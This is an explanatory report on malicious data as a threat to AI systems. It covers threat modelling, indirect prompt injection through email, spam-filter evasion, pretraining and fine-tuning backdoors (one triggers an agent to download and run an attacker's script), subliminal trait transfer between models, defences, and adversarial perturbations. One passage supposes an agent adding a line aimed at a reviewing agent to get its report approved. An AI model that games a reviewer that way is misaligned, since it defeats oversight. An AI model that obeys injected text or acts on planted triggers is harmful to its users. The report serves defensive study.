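# Malicious data as an attack on AI systems, and how to cover it in a threat model

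## What is a threat model, and what counts as malicious data?

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could target in a system, who that attacker might be, which routes they could use and what the result would be. Software engineers have written threat models since the 1990s. Many now have to write one for an AI-enabled system, meaning any product or process in which a trained model's output affects what happens next. Examples include a spam filter, a program that flags tumours on scans and an assistant that answers a person's email.

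AI systems have a weakness that ordinary programs mostly lack. Their behaviour comes largely from data, much of it from strangers, so a stranger who chooses that data well can control some of the behaviour. Malicious data is data that a person or program has made or altered so that an AI system that learns from it or reads it behaves as an attacker wants.

### How engineers model threats

Microsoft's first documented threat modeling method dates from 1999, when Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote an internal paper on threats to the company's products. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) recounts what came of it. Most current methods follow four questions set out in Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well.

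Answering the opening question means listing the assets, or things worth protecting, and drawing a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* counts money, medical images and trained models as assets, along with less tangible ones such as customer trust. The diagram has one symbol each for outside parties, running code, stored data and the flows between them. For an email assistant, the outside parties are the owner and everyone who writes to the owner, the running code is the assistant, and the stored data is the mailbox and calendar. A typical diagram at Microsoft in 2008 had between 10 and 150 elements. Shostack argued for drawing data flows because a great many attacks on software involve data moving through the system, and for AI that argument has become stronger.

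Engineers draw trust boundaries on the diagram, at the points where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted component. One such boundary runs between the assistant's mailbox and the outside world. The system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it. Data that crosses a boundary may need checking, but Shostack cautions that a check makes data trustworthy only for some set of purposes. This limit matters a lot for AI. A mail server can confirm that a message is a well-formed email, but that check offers little protection if an assistant then reads the prose and acts on it.

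To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials make up the name:

- spoofing (a false claim of identity)
- tampering (unauthorised changes to data)
- repudiation (doing something and then denying it)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have)

The team goes through the diagram element by element and checks which of the six STRIDE threats could happen there. Microsoft recommends STRIDE to novices but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. Shostack had found that this advice meant nothing to many engineers, and he compares it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. Both points seem right, and a team new to malicious data probably has the same difficulty as those engineers. STRIDE also fits malicious data a little awkwardly. Someone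 who hides an instruction in an email to the assistant may gain the use of its permission to send mail without faking an identity or altering any stored file. Elevation of privilege is perhaps the closest category.

"AI-based threat modelling" can mean modelling threats *to* AI systems, or using AI to model threats to any system. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) covers the first. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) covers the second. It tested eight language models on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories, and judged the results not good enough to rely on. *PriMod4AI* (2026) does both, using a language model to find privacy threats to AI systems. In conversation, some people also use such phrases for threats *from* AI systems, or even for threats to their own jobs, as Shostack + Friends Blog's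 *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* mentions.

### Models and the data they take in

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly running it on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, that fits a trained model to a particular job or curbs outputs the developer does not want. Once the model is in use, a stage engineers call deployment or inference, its parameters normally stay fixed while it turns new inputs into outputs. Some systems continue training while in use, such as a spam filter that retrains itself on every message it receives.

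This report often refers to three kinds of system. A classifier outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A language model outputs text piece by piece, based on its context, which is all the text and other data available to it at that moment. An agent is a language model that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal. Software around the model runs any tool the output calls for, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A misled agent may therefore take a series of actions, such as sending an email, reading the reply and acting on it, whereas a misled classifier only outputs a wrong label.

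*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model separately. The developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's email all arrive as text in the same context. The taxonomy compares this to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* contrasts this with ordinary software, which treats untrusted input as data, and advises teams to start by mapping where untrusted data enters.

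An input channel is any route by which data reaches a model, in training or in use. One example is the web pages a developer collects for training. Another is retrieval, which means fetching documents from a store or the web and placing them in the model's context.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Vassilev and colleagues group goals under the usual security headings. An attacker may want the email assistant to do the wrong thing (an integrity violation), stop working (an availability breakdown) or leak the owner's letters (a privacy compromise). For systems that generate content, they add misuse, where the attacker wants to get round the system owner's restrictions on its outputs.

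Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's design and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals, but may be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. White-box tests are meant to show the worst case. They can look far-fetched, but a developer who publishes a model's parameters gives everyone much of what a white-box attacker needs. Black-box attackers are rarely completely ignorant. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking a classifier of animals can guess that it learned from pictures of animals. An attacker can collect similar data, train a stand-in model, develop an attack against it, and then try that attack on the real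 target, where it often works.

For malicious data, an attacker's capability often matters more than their knowledge. Influence capability is the attacker's power to place or change data in a given input channel. Someone can write to the assistant's owner without knowing anything about its model, but even an attacker who knows every parameter may have no way to put text in front of it. The attacker's own goals also limit their influence. For example, malicious code must still run after its author has disguised it.

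### A test for malicious data

An attack counts as a malicious data attack if it works because a model learns from or reads the data. Many attacks involve data and an AI company but don't meet this test.

A malicious email can target a person, ordinary software or an AI system. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press chapter on securing AI systems, describes a 2024 case in which criminals who had got into the inbox of a mining company's chief executive used it to instruct the finance chief to wire them millions of dollars. That deceived a person, and it worked without any model reading the email. A second email might carry an attachment that exploits a bug in a document viewer. It attacks ordinary software and would work just as well if machine learning didn't exist. A third might look harmless on screen but contain hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward the owner's invoices to an outside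 address. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text and follows it. Only this third email passes the test. It uses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads on a user's behalf.

Researchers have long drawn similar distinctions. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used "attack" only for attacks on a learning system and called a break-in to a computer an "intrusion". Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to ordinary security taxonomies.

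A real attack can combine malicious data with other methods, so it helps to split it into steps. If someone steals a password, logs in to a company's servers and alters the training data there, the theft and the login are conventional crime, and the altered data is malicious data. Similarly, if a fraudulent email contains extra words that get it past a spam filter, those words are malicious data because they act on the filter, but the fraud itself is not, because it acts on the reader.

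### From spam filters to assistants

Spam filters were where researchers first studied such attacks in earnest. By 2004 spammers had learned to slip innocent words into their messages and to break up telltale ones with stray punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter they studied, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up evidence feature by feature. If the features are words, the score is:

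score = log [P(spam) / P(innocent)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | innocent)]

Words that are more common in spam than in ordinary mail raise a message's score, and words that are more common in ordinary mail lower it. The filter blocks the message if its score exceeds a threshold. The spammer's best response is to bring the score down to the threshold with the changes that weaken the advertisement least, as long as the message is still worth sending. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for such changes, and in their tests it did far better than the standard one.

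Their spammer knew the filter perfectly, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic a year later in *Adversarial Learning*, where they studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. John Graham-Cumming had already shown one way at a conference at MIT in 2004, using POPFile, his own project's filter, as the target. He describes the attack in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then put a remote image in each message to reveal whether it had arrived, and used the results to train a second learning filter on the words that worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past the target filter. Blocking remote images was enough to stop this attack.

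Graham-Cumming called this poisoning, as people in the spam trade did. Today it would be called an evasion attack, an input crafted so that a trained model misclassifies it. Poisoning now means placing malicious examples in a model's training data, and Graham-Cumming tried that as well. His filter rated how strongly a word indicated spam by the word's share of all the spam the filter had seen. He sent it large numbers of one-word spams, each containing a different nonsense word, so that every real spam word made up a smaller share of the total and counted for less. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. It took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 real spams delivered, which he fairly called impractical.

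According to one account, Stern, Mason and Shepherd carried out a simpler attack in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. In one test, the share of messages flagged as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. Vassilev and colleagues say the first poisoning attacks came in 2006 and targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, but the 2004 experiment appears to meet their definition of poisoning.

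In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished system, whether the aim is one particular error or any error, and whether the result is a missed intrusion or a system too unreliable to use. Such attacks drew wider attention in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could fool a deep neural network. Many later papers treat that year as the start of the field. Biggio and Roli object, with good reason, that researchers then spent years rediscovering what earlier work on spam filters had already found.

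Language models changed the tools an attacker needs. Fooling an image classifier with invisible changes to an image generally takes optimisation software, but a sentence of plain English may be enough to fool an assistant that reads email.

### Who makes the data

A person can write malicious data by hand, as the early spammers did, or have an AI write or tune it. Graham-Cumming's second filter is an early and modest example of using AI this way. No Starch Press describes the attackers that defenders face as people, "and sometimes AI directed by people".

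Malicious data can also come from an AI with no malicious human behind it. For example, an agent whose task is to get a report approved might work out that adding a line addressed to the reviewing agent gets it approved faster. Nobody asked for that line, and nobody involved wishes the company harm, but it still meets the test for malicious data because it works by being read by a model. A threat model built around attackers will tend to miss this case, since it usually starts from somebody's motives, skills and budget. A threat model that starts from the data-flow diagram is more likely to catch it, because the report passes from one agent to another no matter who wrote the line. This depends on the engineers having drawn a trust boundary between the two agents, even though both belong to the same company.

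## How can training data plant harmful behaviour in a model?

A stranger's data can first reach a model during training. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on example conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks with checkable results. Each of these datasets is an input channel, and anyone who can add examples to one can try to poison the model.

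Some poisoning makes a model worse overall or biases its output on one topic. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present, such as an odd string of characters, a name or a kind of file path. The model behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a model that writes normally until it meets a certain odd phrase and then produces gibberish. The attacker writes documents that open with ordinary text, continue with the phrase and end in random tokens, and gets them into the pretraining data. At every position in every document, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss:

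loss = −Σ log p(next token | tokens before it)

A poisoned document opens with ordinary text, which has the same effect on the model as text in any other document. The phrase comes next, followed by random tokens. At first the model gives these tokens very low probabilities, so the loss is large and so is the adjustment to the model. The openings and the random tokens vary between poisoned documents, but random tokens always follow the phrase, so the adjustments together strengthen the link between the phrase and random output. Clean documents keep training the model to write sensibly everywhere else, but they do little to undo this link because they don't contain the phrase.

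Clean examples also keep the backdoor hidden. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant covert tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger, which made the misbehaviour easy to catch.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, at least for simple backdoors, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples whatever the size of the model. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data, which implied that bigger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Earlier pretraining experiments gave the attacker 0.1% of the data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens,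 a lot to plant on the web.

They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight pairings of model and dataset. They tried each pairing with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and repeated each of these 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The backdoor was the gibberish one described above.

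To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations:

perplexity = exp(−average log p per token)

Predictable text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if it raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents, no attack succeeded. With 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, and the backdoor started working at similar points in training across sizes.

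A poisoned document averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them hold 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion training tokens. The larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it.

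In fine-tuning, too, a backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. *SilentCall* reports the same pattern for covert tool calls, but with a higher threshold. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000.

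The 250 figure is not fixed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changes with a model's size and with how far its training has progressed. For some attacks, the share of poisoned data may matter more than the count. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a fondness for a person, country or religion, mostly without a trigger, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This is probably because clean data is full of neutral answers to everyday questions, which weaken a slanted opinion, but never contains a secret trigger phrase, so it doesn't weaken the behaviour tied to that phrase. In a threat model, it would probably help to measure poison by number of documents for triggered behaviour and by percentage of the data for slanted opinions.

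The gibberish result also has limits. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, though an attacker could use it to make a model useless on some topic or for some customer. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data slowly weakened it. They did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. They also added the documents to the corpus themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them in from outside.

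### From gibberish to running an attacker's code

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor in a full training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained each one on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands in a terminal. When the trigger was present, the agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the same backdoor can serve many purposes.

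The success rate depended heavily on how the documents expressed the rule. Some imitated chat transcripts in which an assistant meets the trigger and issues the command. Others presented the rule as fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. With the better of two triggers, the prose version succeeded 92.7% of the time in the largest model after all the post-training, compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected.

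The trigger mattered too. An attacker who uses a rare string has to get it in front of the agent, say on a web page, but a file path containing a particular company's name already appears on that company's machines. For the prose documents, the table gives the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
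|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

This measure is generous, since an agent that issued the command on 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%. It may still be the right measure, because a widely used agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

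The 0.1% dose was large, though, at about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, but only with the rare string and with one run at each dose. Success fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% at a tenth of it, and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents. So a harmful backdoor can survive post-training, but these results don't show that a few hundred documents can plant one. The file-path trigger worked almost nine times as well at the full dose and might also work better at low doses, but they did not test this.

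It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. In these experiments success rose with model size, but the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, short texts in the pretraining data that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, models of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, and models of 709 million kept under 15%. The trigger may again explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning data can shift a model's general opinions but doesn't include the trigger string.

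### Getting documents into the corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to plant malicious data in a training set. The first is to buy expired domains. Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired by the time a developer downloads the images. Whoever buys one of those domains controls what the developer receives from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, would cost roughly $60. The second way is to edit Wikipedia. A dataset built from a snapshot keeps whatever an article said at that moment, even if an editor reverts the change an hour later. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5%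 of Wikipedia's tokens, equal to about 0.27% of the open pretraining dataset Dolma.

Both routes exploit a source that the attacker knows in advance. On the open web, an attacker can't tell which pages a crawler will take or which ones a developer's filters will keep. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections and estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data by multiplying three steps:

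P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which software could do. Placing the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result would require comments on nearly 400 million pages, which looks infeasible for most attackers.

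The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments by swapping text into stored copies of pages, and they counted every page with comments as open to the attacker, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. Their planted comments were also fluent questions and answers, and gibberish might be less effective. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because crawlers don't extract the advert's main text.

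Attackers have fewer ways to reach fine-tuning data. Developers often hire outside contractors to write it, and an attacker could get hired, but Souly and colleagues note that how practical this would be is less well studied. An attacker can skip these steps with a document that a system retrieves but doesn't train on, because the document affects the model through its context.

### Data written by another AI

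Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is generated by other models. A biased or poisoned model can therefore pass on its bias or poisoning to later models trained on its output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports a case in which inspecting the data, the obvious safeguard, doesn't help.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction that it loves a particular animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes replies containing anything except numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction about cats in its context. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.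 Students often name the teacher's animal far more than they did before training. Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal state towards cats, which also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. The student can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, and so it also acquires the preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues supported this with a theoretical analysis showing that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial parameters towards the teacher. Much of the effect seems to depend on a few positions in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier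 work on the rare tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the training mostly removed the effect.

If this explanation is right, the same numerical quirks should have little effect on a model with different parameters. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between different architectures when they compared many pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a higher probability of naming the animal than any control student, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the architectures differed, 14% did,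 with a median gain of 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect peaked at medium add-on sizes and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the standing instruction used in training. One student model, trained under an instruction that named ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction and in 0.9% when the instruction named Qwen. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect while training the whole of a very small model, so "artefact" seems too strong. Even a fragile effect is a concern, because a trait that appears only under one particular instruction behaves much like a backdoor.

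A teacher model can pass on harmful behaviours as well as harmless preferences such as a love of wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on 0.0% of the others. In a separate test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both tests, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position. A company that distils its own model has these probabilities, but text published by a stranger doesn't include them. When students trained on text alone, the French backdoor took 4.5 million lists to transfer and peaked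 at 17.0%.

An outside attacker would probably do better with the method of Draganov and colleagues. They instructed a teacher model to favour, for example, Ronald Reagan while giving very short answers to ordinary requests, then discarded every answer in which a keyword search or another model found a trace of this preference. Student models from unrelated families still picked it up. After training on answers written by Google's Gemma-3, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan as its favourite in 74% of test answers, against 0% after training on clean data. The main caveat is again the proportion of poisoned data. In the headline experiments every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned, which fits a malicious supplier of datasets better than someone slipping a few examples into another person's dataset.

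### Synthetic data and AI feedback as carriers

Standard data poisoning rarely spreads from a model to another model trained on its output. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned models by standard methods, had them answer general questions, and found the planted content in fewer than 0.1% of the answers. Standard poisoning targets a narrow topic, and at most 0.24% of the questions in the datasets they examined touched on their chosen topics. They then hid the poison inside normal answers, next to common phrases, so that the model would repeat it whatever the question. This version affected the next model about as strongly as the first. It spreads through training, unlike an infection that passes between agents while they are running.

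Liang and colleagues counted planted text that is visible in the answers. Their measure would miss a trait that passes subliminally, so a synthetic dataset that looks clean is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Models also train on feedback from other models. In one common method, a judge model compares two answers and the training makes the preferred one more likely. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five number lists for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model with an instruction to love a certain animal, and it scored each list as follows:

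score = log p(list | animal-loving instruction) − log p(list | neutral instruction)

The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer, so each comparison carried a single bit of information. Students trained on these choices leaned towards the judge's animal, and students trained on the reversed choices leaned away from it. The effect varied between animals and was weakest for pandas.

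Subtracting a neutral score isolates the bias, but a typical AI judge's score isn't adjusted this way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students with a standard form of reinforcement learning, using only the judge's full score, and still established transfer in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small. A transfer score of 0.035, within the range they found, changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

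Attackers can also poison feedback data openly, with mixed results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured a planted response. The model learned to rate such responses higher, but this carried over only partly to the responses it wrote. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a stronger result for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where a small amount of poisoned data planted a trigger that bypasses the model's safety training.

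### What each defence lets through

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Before training, a developer can check the data's provenance (where each piece came from) and prefer trusted sources, which would exclude a lot of anonymous web text. But provenance records usually describe whole sources, and attackers can plant data within a trusted source. A reputable list of images may include an expired domain that an attacker can take over, and an attacker can post a comment on someone else's honest page. For synthetic data, the record should include the model that generated it and that model's base model, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with a shared base. Even a perfect record won't help if the supplier doesn't know that its own model is biased.

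Filters can catch obvious poison, and Draganov and colleagues confirmed that theirs removed every example of an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-style poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact. The prose documents of Hu and colleagues are harder to filter because they have no chat format to search for and, when the trigger is a file path, no odd string. If 250 documents are enough for an attack, an attacker can also overcome a filter that removes 90% of them by placing ten times as many.

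*Phantom Transfer* is the hardest case for filters. Draganov and colleagues gave an AI judge a full description of the attack, including its target, and it flagged under 6% of the poisoned examples. They also tried having another model paraphrase every answer. GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favourite in 56% of test answers after the judge filtered the pro-UK data and 44% after paraphrasing, compared with 50% in a control that removed a random tenth of the data. None of the 11 defences they tested stopped the attack consistently, though a classifier trained on real samples of the poison blocked it for one target out of four.

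Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. It weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the file-path backdoor stood at 92.0% after training on example conversations, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

After training, a developer can test the model for backdoors, but ordinary capability tests don't reveal them. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one 58.3%. Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly and had another model judge the replies. The judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of a plainly pro-Reagan model, but also in 30% of the evaluations of a clean one. It did much worse when the planted preference depended on a trigger, which testers can find only by chance if they don't already know it.

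Some newer methods examine the data or the parameters instead of the model's answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for instructions that reflect the trait hidden in a dataset. The search worked even on preference data whose effects carry over to different models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses the change in a student's parameters during fine-tuning to identify acquired traits. Both methods look promising, but measuring a parameter change requires a clean starting point, which a model poisoned in pretraining doesn't have.

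Hu and colleagues conclude that the more practical defence is to check an agent's actions just before it takes them, by running it in an isolated environment with few permissions and requiring a person's approval for risky commands. It then matters much less what triggered a command. However, these checks do little against a model whose planted behaviour is to give bad advice or write subtly flawed code, because there is no obviously dangerous command to block.

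## How can crafted inputs deceive, exhaust or copy a model?

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data can often still send the model inputs once it is in use. A single crafted input may cause a wrong answer or increase the owner's computing bill. By sending many inputs, the attacker may collect enough answers to copy the model or expose some of its training data.

### How tiny changes add up

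The spammers of 2004 found their evasion attacks largely by trial and error. Most later research treats the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the original input, y the correct answer, δ the attacker's change and ε the largest change allowed. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker changes the input to raise this loss, whereas a developer training the model changes its parameters to lower it. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

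The limit on the change represents what the attacker has to preserve, which in image research is usually a person's impression that nothing has changed. Researchers commonly measure the size of a change by the number of values altered, the largest change to any one value, or the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A sticker on a road sign makes large changes to a few pixels, while faint noise slightly alters all of them.

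A linear classifier shows why faint noise can be enough. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

Suppose it looks for tumours in scans of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. The changes then all push the same way:

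shift = 0.01 × Σ|wᵢ| = 0.01 × (10,000 × 0.01) = 1

If the classifier reports a tumour whenever the score is above 0, an alteration that lowers a scan's score from 0.8 to −0.2 makes the classifier miss the tumour. Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, random changes of plus or minus 0.01 typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift caused by the crafted alteration. A classifier can therefore do very well in tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker who knows the weights.

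Over a small enough range, neural networks behave roughly as if they were linear. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each input, takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method moves every input one step in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the total change back inside the limit after each one. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces an image from the early research of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after faint noise is added.

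Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. The same pattern often causes errors in networks of a different design too. An attacker can prepare it in advance and apply it to images they have never seen.

### Attacking a model from outside

A white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, can compute the gradient directly. Other attackers can estimate it from the model's answers or use another model's gradient instead.

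The gradient is easiest to estimate when the model returns a numerical score. The attacker changes one input value slightly, measures how much the score changes, and repeats this for each of the other values. For the tumour classifier, this takes 10,001 queries, one for the original scan and one for each pixel. Better methods change many values at once, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

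If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start with an input that the model already misclassifies. They move it towards the original image in small steps and reject any step that restores the right label. The final input is very close to the original, but the model still misclassifies it.

An attacker develops a transfer attack on a stand-in model, so the attack may need no queries to the target. It often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. How well it works depends partly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the stand-in is. Researchers attacked the security firm Proofpoint's email protection system this way, using a "shadow" model they had trained.

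### Stickers, malware and faces

An attacker who can edit a digital image controls every pixel. Outside the computer, a camera sees the attacker's work from changing distances and angles, in changing light. The usual remedy is to optimise for the average over many such conditions:

maximise the average of loss(f(t(x + δ)), y) over transformations t

Each t is a simulated change, such as a rotation, blur or shift in brightness. A pattern that succeeds across most of them has a fair chance of still working when it is printed and photographed. Researchers have used printed spectacle frames to make face recognition systems fail to recognize the wearer or mistake them for someone else, and black and white stickers to make a classifier misclassify road signs. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they process many overlapping regions of a scene at different scales, and the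 attack has to work in all the relevant ones.

Other sensors have similar weaknesses. A lidar unit measures distance by timing reflections of its own laser pulses, so an attacker who fires well-timed pulses at it may be able to make it detect an object that isn't there. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that alters a recording so that it sounds almost the same to a listener, but a speech recogniser transcribes it as any text the attacker chooses.

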